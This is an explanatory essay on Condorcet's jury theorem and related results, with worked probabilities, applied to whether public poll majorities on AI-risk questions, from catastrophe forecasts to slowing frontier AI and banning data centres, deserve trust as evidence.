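# Jury theorems, cognitive diversity and public majorities on AI risk

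## What the theorems say and the questions put to them

Jury theorems relate the size of a group to the probability that its majority vote picks the correct answer. The French philosopher and mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet published the earliest one in 1785. It shows that the majority of a large group is almost certainly right if each voter is right slightly more often than wrong and voters' errors are independent of one another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), such results are the technical core of epistemic arguments for democracy, which hold that democracies tend to reach good decisions as well as fair ones.

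The same reasoning applies to public opinion on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Suppose most respondents to a national poll agree that AI could cause a catastrophe, or that the government should slow its development. Few of them know how an AI system works. An official who has to act on the poll can treat it as a record of what people want, which already counts for something in a democracy. She can also treat it as evidence that the majority is right, and Condorcet's theorem seems to support this. If each respondent is slightly more likely to be right than wrong, the theorem implies that the majority of a thousand respondents can have a better than 99% chance of being right. The public's judgment would then deserve trust even though hardly any respondent's judgment would on its own.

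Nobody disputes the mathematics, and a proof takes half a page. The argument depends on whether real voters meet the theorem's conditions when they answer questions about AI.

### Condorcet's theorem

Condorcet's *Essai* (1785) applies probability theory to decisions by vote. According to Swetz and Barnett's *Mathematical Treasures* (2020), its purpose was to find out when members of a society can have enough assurance that juries and electorates decide correctly. A jury decides correctly when it convicts the guilty and frees the innocent. Condorcet took the correct choice for an electorate to be the candidate or law that would best serve the common good. He assumed that voters give their honest opinion of what would serve it best, and that they can be mistaken.

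In modern terms the theorem concerns a group of n voters, where n is odd so that no tie can arise. It rests on five assumptions:

- There are exactly two options.
- One of them is correct, by a standard that does not depend on the vote.
- Every voter has the same probability p of voting for the correct option, and p is greater than one half. This is the competence assumption.
- Whether one voter is right tells you nothing about whether another is right. This is the independence assumption, and a secret ballot does not guarantee it, since voters who follow the same news can make the same mistake alone in the booth.
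- Votes are sincere: each voter votes for the option that he or she believes correct.

The probability M(n) that the majority is correct is then

M(n) = Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, with k running from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n. Two conclusions follow. M(n) rises as n grows, and M(n) approaches 1 as n grows without limit.

Formal statements of the theorem usually don't list sincerity as an assumption, because it is already covered by p, the probability that a vote is correct, whatever the voter privately believes. A resident who judges a question correctly but votes the other way to protect the value of her house counts as having voted incorrectly.

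In *Jury Theorems*, a 2020 handbook chapter, Dietrich and Spiekermann call the claim that reliability rises with group size the growing-reliability thesis, and the claim that it approaches certainty the infallibility thesis. In their view, the infallibility thesis is wrong in almost all real applications and should be dropped, while the growing-reliability thesis holds under weaker, more realistic assumptions. This limits what the theorem can show about public majorities on AI. Its more careful defenders now claim that a larger public is more reliable than a smaller one of the same kind, but a group can become more reliable with size and still often be wrong.

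### Why it holds, and how fast

Siscoe's *Marquis de Condorcet's Jury Theorem and Democracy* works through a case with three jurors, each with a 60% chance of reaching the right verdict. The majority is right if all three are right (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 21.6%) or if exactly two are, which can happen in three ways, each with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 14.4%. The total is 64.8%, a little better than one juror alone. With 25 such jurors, the majority's chance of being right rises to 84.6%.

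Why do extra voters always help? Shteingart, Marom and colleagues (2020), in *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, give a short proof that imagines two newcomers joining a group of odd size. The newcomers can change the result only if the old group stood one vote from a tie. If the old majority was wrong by one vote, two correct newcomers rescue the decision. If it was right by one vote, two mistaken newcomers spoil it. Work out both probabilities and rescues turn out to be more likely than spoilings in the ratio p to 1 − p, which at p = 0.55 is 55 to 45. The net gain from adding two voters to a group of n = 2m + 1 is

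C(n, m) · (p(1 − p))ᵐ⁺¹ · (2p − 1),

which is positive whenever p exceeds one half. Going from one voter to three at p = 0.55 adds 0.55 × 0.45 × 0.10, or about 0.025, and takes the majority from 0.550 to 0.575.

The approach to certainty comes from the law of large numbers. Over many independent trials, the share of successes settles close to the probability of success in each. Each vote is like a toss of the same coin, slightly biased towards the truth, so in a large group the share of correct votes will lie close to p. If p is above one half, a share close enough to p is too, and the majority is right. The typical distance between the share and p is √(p(1 − p)/n), which shrinks as the group grows. For 101 voters at p = 0.55 it is about 0.05, so the majority is wrong only if the share falls short of p by at least about that much, which happens about one time in six. For 1,001 voters it is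 under 0.016, and a shortfall of 0.05 is very rare.

The table gives the probability that the majority is correct, from the formula for M(n).

| Voters | p = 0.51 | p = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.510 | 0.550 |
| 11 | 0.527 | 0.633 |
| 101 | 0.580 | 0.844 |
| 1,001 | 0.737 | 0.999 |
| 10,001 | 0.977 | above 0.999999 |

The columns differ widely because the number of voters a group needs grows with the inverse square of the margin over one half. A margin five times smaller therefore calls for about 25 times as many voters. A group needs about 950 members to reach a 0.999 probability of a correct majority at p = 0.55, and about 24,000 at p = 0.51. Under the theorem's assumptions, the majority in a typical opinion poll of around a thousand people is almost certainly right if respondents are right 55% of the time, but wrong about one time in four if they are right 51% of the time. Nobody can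 measure lay competence on AI risk finely enough to tell these cases apart.

Shteingart and colleagues show that, when voters are equally competent whichever option is correct, the strength of the evidence from a vote depends only on p and the winning margin in votes. Each vote of margin multiplies the odds in favour of the majority's answer by p/(1 − p). Suppose 520 people answer yes and 481 no, a margin of 39, and the official initially thought yes had one chance in twenty of being correct. A small change in the p she assumes then makes a large difference to her conclusion. At p = 0.55, the vote multiplies her odds by about 2,500, and she should be more than 99% confident in yes. At p = 0.51, it multiplies them by a little under five, and her confidence should be about 20%.

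Urken (2008), in *Grokking Condorcet's 1785 Essai*, draws on the historian Keith Baker to report that Condorcet repeatedly stressed that the voters' competence (p), or "enlightenment", mattered more than any other feature of a voting system. Condorcet even allowed that a single enlightened leader could sometimes decide as well as a group, or better. Daston (2007), in *Condorcet and the Meaning of Enlightenment*, opens with the figure 0.999993, the probability of a correct conviction that Condorcet thought a just society should require. To reach that probability, a majority vote needs about 1,900 voters at p = 0.55 and about 47,000 at p = 0.51.

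He also had a rule for deference, which Urken takes from Baker as well: it is rational to defer to a group's judgment only if you are less likely to be right than the group is. By that rule, someone who is right nine times in ten about AI should defer to the majority of 1,001 independent voters at p = 0.55, which is right 999 times in a thousand, but not to the majority of 1,001 such voters at p = 0.51. The rule is a good one for the official with the poll, but she can apply it only if she has some idea of the public's competence. The theorem does not estimate that competence, because it takes p as an input.

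### Who builds on the theorem and who rejects it

Siscoe spells out the analogy between juries and democracies. Citizens cast secret ballots, much as jurors make up their own minds. Schools and news sources inform citizens, much as lawyers present evidence to a jury. Electorates are also far larger than juries, so if all of Condorcet's assumptions held, democracies would pick the better candidate almost every time. Most people think democracies don't, so either most people are wrong or at least one assumption fails in ordinary politics.

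Political theorists had largely forgotten Condorcet's theorem until the economist Duncan Black rediscovered his work in 1958. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives four works as examples of the view that jury theorems are central tools for justifying democracy. Christian List and Robert Goodin (2001) extended the result from two options to any number, and showed that each voter then only needs to be more likely to pick the correct option than any particular wrong one. Hélène Landemore, in *Democratic Reason* (2013), combines the power of majority voting with the benefits of diversity in the discussion before a vote. Goodin and Kai Spiekermann, in *An Epistemic Theory of Democracy* (2018), use jury theorems to assess institutions such as representation and two-chamber legislatures, and habits such as taking cues from a party. Franz Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) had earlier proved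 that larger groups are more reliable even on weaker assumptions than Condorcet's, though their result does not imply, as his does, that very large groups are almost certain to be right.

The critics attack different assumptions. Black himself dismissed the idea that elections have an independent standard of correctness. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), doubted that votes could be independent enough. David Estlund, in *Democratic Authority* (2008), rejects the competence assumption and calls the theorem "too shaky a basis". Elizabeth Anderson (2006) finds both its assumptions and its conclusions implausible, and worries that focusing on vote-counting distracts theorists from how democracies experiment and learn. Estlund and Anderson both think that the quality of democratic decisions matters to the case for democracy, but they object to resting that case on Condorcet.

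These objections considerably weaken Condorcet's original theorem. Later jury theorems relax its independence and competence assumptions in ways that answer some of the objections, but their conclusions fall short of near-certainty. Black's objection is different because no adjustment to p helps if a question has no correct answer.

### The theorem about diversity

The diversity-trumps-ability theorem, which Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004, often appears beside Condorcet's in arguments for democracy, but it concerns joint problem-solving rather than voting. Hong and Page consider people searching for the best solution to a hard problem, each of whom searches in his or her own way and eventually gets stuck. Members of a group work on one solution together, so when one gets stuck another may see a way forward, and they can all recognise an improvement when someone finds it. Under the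 conditions Hong and Page specify, a group drawn at random from a large pool of problem-solvers outperforms a group of the best individuals, because the best tend to search alike and get stuck in the same places.

People easily stretch the result to politics. *Great minds think different*, a paper on cognitive diversity and gene editing, pairs it with William Buckley's quip that he would sooner entrust the United States government to the first 400 names in the Boston telephone directory than to the Harvard faculty. Buckley was talking about who should govern, which involves votes, interests and disputed goals as well as problems to solve. The kind of task matters even in research on groups. According to the review of earlier work in *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, diversity counts for more than individual ability when a group estimates a quantity,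 but ability tends to count for more when the problem is technical and hard. This pattern makes it harder to apply Hong and Page's conclusion to technical questions about AI.

### Three questions about AI

"AI risk" covers very different kinds of questions, and a public majority may deserve trust on some but not others.

Question A is whether AI will cause a defined catastrophe by a given date, such as an event that kills at least a million people before 2040. The voter's answer is a forecast, so her hopes and politics have no bearing on whether it is correct. To do better than chance, she needs some grasp of what AI systems can do, how fast they are improving, who might misuse them and how well safeguards work, or she needs to know whose forecasts to follow. Here p is the probability that her yes or no matches what happens.

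Question B is whether the government should slow the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems at any given time. To answer it, a voter has to forecast how a slowdown would affect the risk, how it would affect medicine, incomes and research, and what other countries would do in the meantime, then weigh these against one another. Two people with identical forecasts can answer differently because one cares more about a small chance of disaster and the other about delaying the benefits. If the theorem applies here at all, "correct" must mean something like Condorcet's standard for laws, the choice that best serves the common good.

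Question C is whether a particular town should ban data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI systems run on. The answer depends on local electricity bills, water, noise, land, jobs and tax revenue. Most of these have little to do with AI itself, and a resident may know more about some of them than any AI researcher. She also has to live with the result, so she may vote for what suits her own street. A town's vote to ban data centres is therefore weak evidence about question A, even if many of those who supported the ban were thinking about catastrophe.

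### The checks

Anyone who wants to treat a public majority on such questions as evidence can test the case in eight steps.

1. Put a question that has a correct answer, because otherwise a probability of being right has no meaning.
2. Estimate how often a lay voter is right, since below one half, as MathWorld notes, adding voters makes the majority less reliable.
3. Look for causes that make voters err together, such as one misleading story that reaches millions of people.
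4. Check whether votes report what voters believe, or whether they serve an interest or express a loyalty.
5. Compare a large electorate with a small expert panel, because a few highly competent people may beat a great many slightly competent ones.
6. Test whether the argument from diversity applies, given that Hong and Page proved their result for problem-solving under particular conditions.
7. See what information and discussion do to the verdict, which may become better founded or merely more uniform.
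8. Divide the decision between citizens and experts, so that each group answers the part of the question on which it has the better claim to be right.

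## First step: put a question that has a correct answer

Condorcet's theorem assumes that the question has a correct answer that does not depend on the vote. *Epistemic Democracy* (List and Goodin, 2001) uses this requirement to separate two views of voting. Epistemic democrats believe that some outcome is best whatever procedure people use, and they favour procedures that tend to find it. Pure proceduralists believe there is no such outcome, and that a result is right because people reached it in the proper way.

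If the official with the AI poll takes the proceduralist view, she defines the correct answer as whatever the majority picks. Any majority is then certain to be right, whether it is three people or three million. She may still have good reason to obey the result, but she can't learn anything about AI from it, because no result could have been mistaken.

### What can make an answer correct

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes logical, empirical and normative facts, where normative facts concern what is valuable or what people ought to do. When logicians vote on whether an argument is valid, the correct answer depends only on logical facts. It also depends on empirical facts when climate scientists forecast the average global temperature in 2100, and on normative facts as well when a parliament decides whether to spend more on health. Question A, the forecast of a catastrophe,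 is empirical. Questions B and C, on slowing AI and banning data centres, are normative with a large empirical part.

People who doubt that moral truths exist in the way that facts about temperature do can still apply jury theorems to some questions with a "should" in them. The theorems require only that a standard exists before the vote and does not depend on who votes, how they discuss the matter or how anyone counts. Constructivists, who think people make moral standards rather than discover them, can accept that. If a town adopted a plan five years ago that puts drinking water ahead of all other uses of its river, then whether the plan requires a ban on data centres has a correct answer, even for a resident who regards the plan as only a local agreement. If the town has no plan, and residents are using the vote to decide what they value, there is no prior standard for their votes to match.

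Hawthorne, in *Voting in Search of the Public Good*, separates the question of whether a public good exists from the question of whether voters can find it. On the first, he thinks the difficulty is choosing among several plausible accounts. He sketches five, from Aristotle, Locke, Rousseau, Mill and Rawls, and on each of them one policy can be better than another. Hawthorne doesn't need to choose among them for his argument, but an official who wants to interpret a vote does, because voters who rely on different accounts are answering different questions. A slowdown of AI might be the better policy on Locke's account, which stresses peace, safety, liberty and property, if it protects lives. It might be the worse one on Aristotle's, which stresses the conditions for a fulfilling life, if it delays treatments that people need to live well.

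### The objection that politics has no truth to track

Duncan Black doubted that elections have an independent standard of correctness, and Russell Muirhead has more recently raised a similar doubt about politics in general. Landemore argues in *Majority Rule and the Wisdom of Crowds* that, other things equal, majority rule gives a group its best chance of picking the right answer, and that democracy is valuable partly for this reason. Muirhead instead holds that democracy owes its value to the legitimacy of its procedures. In his view, much of politics consists of deciding what counts as a problem, or of balancing claims that nobody can satisfy in full, and such matters have no single right answer. People disagree, for example, over whether the main problem with AI is lost jobs, concentrated power or human extinction, and they have to settle on a problem before they can look for the right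 solution to it.

*Politics Must Get it Right Sometimes* (2016), a reply to Muirhead, argues that purely procedural accounts of legitimacy fail, so if democracy is legitimate, that must be partly because it can get things right. In *The Epistemic Dimension of Democratic Authority*, Estlund starts from the modest assumption that, for many political choices, some alternatives are better than others by a standard that is in some way objective. His example is the supposition that a progressive income tax is more just than a flat rate. That is enough for a jury theorem, which needs one of two options to be better than the other but does not need either to be ideal. These arguments show at most that some political questions have correct answers, so the official still has to establish that hers does.

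According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the real problem in politics is often an ambiguous question. In a presidential election, for example, voters may be judging who would best promote the public good or who would best satisfy citizens' preferences. Dietrich and Spiekermann make the same point about Britain's membership of the European Union. Asking voters whether they "prefer" to remain invites them to state a preference. Asking whether membership is "better", or "better for the UK", invites two different judgments that could be mistaken. The referendum of 2016 used "should", which might mean any of these. (How polls on AI are worded is a matter for the worked case.)

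Ambiguity in a poll question can make the result a matter of chance even when every respondent is competent. Suppose some respondents to a poll on slowing AI are thinking about whether a slowdown would make catastrophe less likely, and the rest about whether it would leave their country better off in ten years. Suppose also that the correct answers are yes to the first question and no to the second, and that each respondent has a 60% chance of being right about the question they have in mind. If half the respondents have each question in mind, the expected share of yes votes is half of 60% plus half of 40%, which is 50%, so yes and no are equally likely to win. If 70% are thinking about catastrophe, the expected share rises to 54%, and yes wins a poll of a thousand people about 99 times in a hundred. A pollster could therefore change the winner by changing how respondents understand the question,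 without changing anyone's beliefs about AI.

### Question A: an answer that may come late or never

Question A has a correct answer once someone has defined its terms. For example, someone has to decide whether AI counts as the cause if an engineered virus kills a million people and its makers designed it with the help of an AI system. Events will then determine the answer, which everyone will know by the start of 2040 at the latest. The delay doesn't make the answer any less correct, but the official has to act before she can check how well the voters did.

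Another difficulty is that people may act on a forecast. Suppose a majority predicts a catastrophe and the government responds with safeguards that prevent it. The prediction then turns out false because people believed it, so the correct answer depended on the vote, which the theorems rule out. The official can fix this by asking whether AI will cause such an event before 2040 if the government adopts no new restrictions. If the government does adopt restrictions, no later event can show whether the majority was right. But most people would say there is still a fact about what would have happened, and a jury theorem needs only that.

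### Question B: a probability and a tolerance for risk

Ana wants the government to slow AI if the chance of catastrophe is above 1%, and Ben only if it is above 10%. Both have read the same evidence and believe the chance is 5%. Ana votes for the slowdown and Ben votes against it, and neither is mistaken about AI.

Their thresholds come from how they weigh two losses. Suppose both think that a slowdown would cause a certain loss and remove the risk entirely. The slowdown is then worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe times the loss from catastrophe is greater than the loss from the slowdown, so a voter's threshold is the loss from the slowdown divided by the loss from catastrophe. Ana's 1% means that she thinks catastrophe is a hundred times as bad as the slowdown, and Ben's 10% means that he thinks it is ten times as bad. They vote differently even though they agree about the risk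 and what a slowdown would do. Real thresholds also depend on forecasts. Someone who thinks a slowdown would remove only half the risk will have a threshold twice as high, so two people can disagree about B for factual reasons even if they agree about the risk.

Suppose 600 voters have Ben's threshold and 400 have Ana's. If they all believe that the chance of catastrophe is 2%, the slowdown loses by 600 to 400. If they all believe it is 9%, the slowdown loses by the same margin, so the official can't tell from the count whether voters put the risk at 2% or 9%. If 600 voters had Ana's threshold and 400 had Ben's, the slowdown would win at either figure. Between 2% and 9%, the result depends entirely on how many voters hold each threshold.

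A moral realist may reply, perhaps correctly, that one ratio of losses is right and that either Ana or Ben has it wrong. In that case, the vote would be evidence about the right ratio if voters were more often right than wrong about it, but knowing more about AI would not make them better at judging it. A society can also set a ratio in advance, for instance in a law that fixes how much to spend on preventing a given risk of death. Voters can then be right or wrong about whether a slowdown meets that standard.

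### When the evidence cannot settle the matter

A question may have a correct answer that nobody can yet find reliably. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls a question underdetermined when everything that could influence the voters, including all the evidence, fails to settle which answer is true. In a criminal trial, for example, the complete evidence may support guilt even though the defendant is innocent. Every juror who weighed that evidence perfectly would convict, so adding more such jurors would not correct the verdict.

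This limits how reliable any group can be. Suppose that someone who weighed all today's evidence perfectly would answer a certain yes-or-no question about AI correctly 70% of the time. Each lay voter has a 62.5% chance of reaching the same answer as this ideal reader, independently of the others. A voter is then right with probability 0.625 × 0.70 + 0.375 × 0.30 = 0.55. With p = 0.55 and 1,001 voters, Condorcet's formula gives a 0.999 chance of a correct majority. But the formula assumes that the votes are fully independent, and these all depend on the same evidence. A majority of 1,001 will almost certainly agree with the ideal reader, so it is right about 70% of the time, and so is a majority of ten million.

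The limit on a majority's accuracy differs from question to question. It may be close to certainty when the question is whether AI systems will be able to do a task next year that they can nearly do now, but barely above one half when the question is whether they will cause a catastrophe in the 2030s. Only better evidence raises the limit, and adding voters doesn't usually provide any.

They can in special cases. The encyclopedia considers doctors who each run a separate test on the same patient, so each doctor adds new information. If the tests were independent and each was more likely right than wrong, the majority would become almost certain to be right as more doctors were added. But something about the patient's body could still spoil all the tests at once. Of the three questions, Question C comes closest to this case. If a hundred residents near an existing data centre each report whether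 its hum keeps them awake, each report adds information. Few people have private evidence of that kind about AI catastrophe.

Mathematical conjectures are not underdetermined, because logical facts fix whether they are true. Mathematicians can still be collectively wrong about one, because the proof may be hard to see.

### Very specific answers

David Estlund pointed out that the options in a vote can usually be divided further, which is a problem for the competence assumption. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. In Dietrich and Spiekermann's version, a town chooses between a road bridge and a footbridge. "Road bridge" covers many designs, with one lane or two, with or without street lights. The town could instead choose between one design, say a two-lane road bridge with plants and no lights, and every other bridge. The best bridge is the same as before, but voters' chances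 of picking the correct option may be very different. If that one design is the best, most voters will probably miss it, because any single design out of so many seems unlikely to be the best. Dietrich and Spiekermann compare it to the claim that you ate exactly 139 corn flakes this morning, which you would doubt even if it were true.

The Stanford Encyclopedia calls the same difficulty the problem of incredible truths. Its example is a panel judging whether global temperature will rise by 2.3 degrees. The evidence may fit 2.2 or 2.4 degrees just as well, so if the rise is going to be 2.3, each panel member may have well under an even chance of saying so.

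Forecasts of AI catastrophe easily take this form. Suppose the poll is about whether AI will cause a million deaths from an engineered virus in 2036, and the chance of this is 2%. Each respondent has a 10% chance of answering yes if the event is coming, and a 2% chance if it is not. Respondents are then right about 96% of the time on average. But if the event is coming, each has a 90% chance of being wrong, so the majority will almost certainly miss it.

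Dietrich and Spiekermann reply that Estlund overstated the problem. They argue that it arises only when one option is much more specific than the other, and that voters' average competence stays above one half, as it does here. Both points are correct, and jury theorems that use average competence still hold. But those theorems are little help to an official worried about a rare disaster, because she needs voters to be competent when the disaster is coming.

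She can learn more from the number of yes votes than from which answer won. With the figures above, about 100 of the 1,001 respondents would be expected to vote yes if the event is coming, and about 20 if it is not. Most would vote no either way, but 100 yes votes would be overwhelming evidence that the event is coming, provided that respondents' errors were independent. The rule for turning a winning margin into odds would mislead her badly here, because it assumes that voters are equally competent whichever answer is correct. In practice she won't know the rates of 10% and 2%, and she should distrust any majority that says a narrowly defined disaster won't happen.

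### More than two options

Few policy questions have only two possible answers. List and Goodin extended Condorcet's theorem to questions with more, using plurality voting, in which the option with the most votes wins even without a majority. If voters choose independently and each is more likely to pick the correct option than any particular wrong one, the correct option is more likely than any other to win, and its chance of winning approaches certainty as the number of voters grows.

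Voters can therefore be wrong more often than right and still choose correctly as a group. In one of List and Goodin's examples, each voter has a 40% chance of choosing the correct option and a 30% chance of choosing each of two wrong ones. The correct option only has to get more votes than each of the others, and in a large enough group the shares settle close to 40%, 30% and 30%. The table gives List and Goodin's probabilities for small electorates. The last column gives the remaining probability, that two or more options tie for first place.

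| Voters | Correct option wins | A wrong option wins | Tie for first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.419 | 0.356 | 0.225 |
| 31 | 0.581 | 0.324 | 0.095 |
| 51 | 0.666 | 0.266 | 0.068 |
| 71 | 0.726 | 0.216 | 0.058 |

With 1,001 voters, the probability that the correct option wins is above 0.999. It grows much more slowly when voters are barely better than chance. List and Goodin find that if each voter has a 34% chance of choosing the correct option and a 33% chance of choosing each of the other two, the correct option wins less than half the time even with 1,001 voters. The official can do somewhat better by collecting full rankings. With 51 voters in the 40–30–30 example, the correct option wins with probability 0.760 under the Borda count, which awards points by rank, compared with 0.666 under plurality.

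The result depends on keeping the options separate. Suppose the choices are to pause frontier AI, to license it or to leave it alone. A pause is the correct choice, and 40% of voters favour it, while 30% favour each of the others. In a three-way vote the pause wins. If the pollster offers only "pause" and "let development continue", supporters of licensing and of leaving AI alone will probably choose the second, and the pause loses by 60 to 40. If leaving AI alone is instead the correct choice and has the 40%, a poll on whether to "slow AI or not" will probably unite supporters of a pause and of licensing, and the correct choice again loses by 60 to 40. List and Goodin take the options as given, though they quote the political scientist William Riker's warning that no method of reducing many options to two is fair, because people can rig them all.

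### Rewriting question B

Jury theorems do not apply to the question "Should the government slow frontier AI development?" as worded. An official can rewrite it in six steps so that they do.

1. **Say what would make an answer wrong.** The word "should" leaves this open. She might decide that she wants to know whether a slowdown would reduce the risk of catastrophe and what it would cost. If she can think of nothing except the vote that could settle the matter, she should stop here and treat the result as a record of what people want.
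2. **Replace the vague words.** "Slow frontier AI development" could become "require a government licence, from January 2028, to train any AI model that needs more computing power than every model before it".
3. **Separate the forecasts and give each a date.** Would the licence make an AI-caused event that kills a million people before 2040 less likely? Will regulators take more than a year, on average, to decide the first ten applications? How would the licence change average household income in 2035?
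4. **Put the trade-off in a question of its own.** How much income would you give up to reduce the chance of such an event by one percentage point? Unless the society already has a standard for this, the replies are preferences.
5. **Make the options comparable.** For income, "at least 1% lower", "within 1% either way" and "at least 1% higher" work better than one exact figure against everything else. If real alternatives to the licence exist, she should list them separately.
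6. **Judge what the best reader of the evidence could know.** Public records will settle how long regulators take. Whether the licence reduces the risk of catastrophe involves comparing two futures, of which only one will happen, and today's evidence may leave even an ideal reader little better than a coin toss.

After the sixth step, she may need to return to the third to look for a forecast with a nearer date or better evidence. The eighth step covers how to combine the answers into a decision and whether citizens should vote on the parts or on the whole. If Ana and Ben were given the rewritten questions, they would agree on every forecast and disagree about the trade-off.

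## Second step: estimate how often a lay voter is right

After turning her question into forecasts that events can settle, an official needs to estimate p, the probability that a lay voter gets such a forecast right. The exact value matters less than whether it is above or below one half. A large majority is almost certainly right if p is even slightly above one half, and almost certainly wrong if p is even slightly below.

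### When voters do worse than chance

If each voter is right with probability 0.45, Condorcet's theorem works in reverse, and a majority is wrong as often as it would be right at p = 0.55. A majority of 101 voters is right about 16% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 less than once in a thousand votes. Even at p = 0.49, a majority of 1,001 is right only about 26% of the time. The formula for the gain from two extra voters contains the factor 2p − 1, which is negative here, so each extra pair makes the majority less likely to be right. The best group size is therefore one, and the official would do better to ask a single randomly chosen voter, who is right 45% of the time.

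She rarely knows whether her voters are right more or less than half the time, and that doubt limits what she can learn from any poll. When she was certain that p = 0.55, the earlier poll of 520 votes to 481 multiplied her odds on yes by about 2,500. Suppose instead that she gives an 80% chance to p being 0.55 and a 20% chance to it being 0.45. The multiplier is then (0.8 × 2,500 + 0.2) / (0.8 + 0.2 × 2,500), or about 4, and her confidence in yes rises from 5% to about 17%. With these beliefs, a bigger poll or a wider margin can't push the multiplier past 4, which is the odds she gives that p is 0.55. If she thinks 0.45 and 0.55 are equally likely, the multiplier is 1, and she learns nothing however lopsided the vote.

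Condorcet knew that a majority is likely to be wrong when each voter is right less than half the time. In the *Essai* he warned that it can be dangerous to give "a democratic constitution to an unenlightened people". He meant more than a lack of schooling. According to Daston, he thought the great obstacle to enlightenment was prejudice, by which he meant a false belief instilled by authority and held passively, often through repetition. A voter with no beliefs can only guess, and will be right half the time. Voters usually need false beliefs to do worse than that.

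### The miracle of aggregation

The best-known defence of ignorant electorates is what political scientists call the miracle of aggregation. Most voters know nothing and guess, the argument goes, but their guesses cancel out and the few who know the answer decide the vote. Romaniega Sancho (2021), in *On the Probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, defines it as the case in which a small fraction of voters is always right and everyone else has p = 0.5.

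Suppose 5% of voters know the answer and 95% toss a coin. Average competence is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.525. In a poll of 1,001 people, the 50 who know give the correct answer a 50-vote lead. The other 951 will typically favor one side by about 31 votes, so they erase the lead only about one time in twenty. The lead grows in proportion to the number of voters, while the typical margin among the coin-tossers grows only with the square root of that number, so the correct answer becomes almost certain to win as the poll gets larger.

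The economist Bryan Caplan attacked this argument in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007). He compared the American public's beliefs about the economy with those of professional economists, and found that the public's errors mostly leaned the same way. Laypeople tended to underrate the benefits of foreign trade, for example. Such errors don't cancel out. Suppose the 95% who don't know the answer are right 47% of the time instead of 50%. Average competence falls to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.47, or about 0.497, and the majority becomes less reliable as the electorate grows. The table gives the probability that the majority is correct when 5% of voters always know the answer.

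| Voters | The rest are right 50% of the time | The rest are right 47% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 69% | 47% |
| 1,001 | 95% | 41% |
| 10,001 | above 99.99% | 24% |
| 100,001 | above 99.99% | 1% |

The break-even point is 47.4%. In general, if a share s of voters always know the answer, the others must be right more than (0.5 − s)/(1 − s) of the time for the majority to tend to be right. If a fifth of voters know the answer, the others need to be right only 38% of the time.

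Both sides of this dispute assume that informed voters are always right, which is plausible for a question about the powers of the Senate but not for a forecast about AI. Suppose the informed 5% are right 70% of the time. If everyone else tosses a fair coin, average competence is 0.51, and a majority of 1,001 voters is right about 74% of the time. Average competence now drops below one half if the others are right slightly less than 49% of the time. So for question A, a very slight lean toward the wrong answer among uninformed voters could outweigh the informed voters' knowledge.

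Ignorance of a subject does not prove that such a lean exists. Samaržija (2021), in *Condorcetov teorem porote u suvremenim epistemičkim uvjetima*, a Zagreb master's thesis, reviews decades of research on voters and concludes that most know very little about politics. She adds that the majority goes wrong only if people make similar mistakes, and argues that shared cultural prejudices make this likely on questions of group identity. Whether the public shares a prejudice about AI, and in which direction, depends on what causes voters to make the same mistakes, which the third step covers.

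### Voters with different levels of competence

Condorcet's original theorem does not cover electorates whose members differ in competence, but later versions do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that a very large majority is almost certain to be right if voters are competent on average, even when many of them are individually worse than chance. The official could never measure a thousand voters individually, but this result means she needs to estimate only their average competence.

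Voters with very unequal competence can do better than equally competent voters with the same average. *More, better or different?* (2024), a paper on whether to enlarge a jury or train it, illustrates this with a theorem that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1956. Three jurors who are each right 70% of the time reach the correct verdict 78.4% of the time. If two jurors are always right and the third is right only 10% of the time, the average is still 70%, but the verdict is always correct because the two good jurors outvote the bad one. When the average is low, unequal competence can make the verdict worse. Three jurors who are each right 30% of the time reach the correct verdict 21.6% of the time, while two who are always wrong and one who is right 90% of the time never reach it.

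An average above one half does not guarantee that every addition to the group helps. If two jurors who toss coins join the three jurors at 70%, the average is still 62%, but the chance of a correct verdict falls from 78.4% to 72.1%. As the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, the claim that reliability grows with size fails once newcomers may be less competent than existing members. The claim holds if the larger group is a fresh random draw from the same population. A pollster who randomly samples 2,000 people instead of 1,000 gets roughly the same mix of competence, but a campaign that brings out people who would not otherwise have voted may change the mix.

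### Is average competence likely to exceed one half?

Romaniega Sancho asks how likely the theorem's conclusion is before anyone has evidence about the voters. He draws each voter's unknown competence at random from a distribution with a mean of exactly one half, which favours neither competence nor incompetence. He proves that, with probability 1, the majority's chance of being right does not approach certainty as the electorate grows.

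If every voter's competence is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, adding voters does not make the majority more reliable, because voters who are better than chance and voters who are worse nearly balance. With 1,001 voters, average competence will typically be within about 0.009 of one half, a lean so small that chance variation in the votes can easily reverse it. With 100 times as many voters, the share of correct votes varies less by chance, but average competence is also about ten times closer to one half. About two times in three, the competences drawn will give the majority between a 24% and a 76% chance of being right, and this range is much the same for a thousand voters as for a million.

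If the mean of the distribution is even slightly above one half, the result flips and the majority of a large enough electorate is almost certain to be right, whereas a mean below one half makes it almost certain to be wrong. Romaniega Sancho calls the theorem a double-edged sword and concludes that people should not invoke it without strong evidence that voters are competent. He proposes to repair majority rule by giving extra weight to votes from people who score well on some measure of rationality, while every vote counts at least once. He shows that this can work even when most voters are worse than chance, as long as some are better and the measure is accurate enough, which is a demanding condition for a subject as new as AI.

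His argument has three weak points. First, he draws each voter's competence separately. If all voters share a single unknown p, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the theorem's conclusion holds with probability one half rather than zero, as he acknowledges. Real electorates are somewhere in between, since people learn from the same schools and newspapers, and a question that is hard for one person is usually hard for most. Second, the probability of zero depends on the mean competence being exactly one half. Someone who knows nothing about voters has no reason to be sure that the mean is 0.500 and not 0.501 or 0.499. If she thinks it is equally likely to be above or below one half, she should again expect the majority of a very large electorate to be right about half the time. Third, he assumes that votes are independent, so his argument doesn't cover shared errors. It does show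 that the official can't take competence for granted and needs evidence about the particular voters and question.

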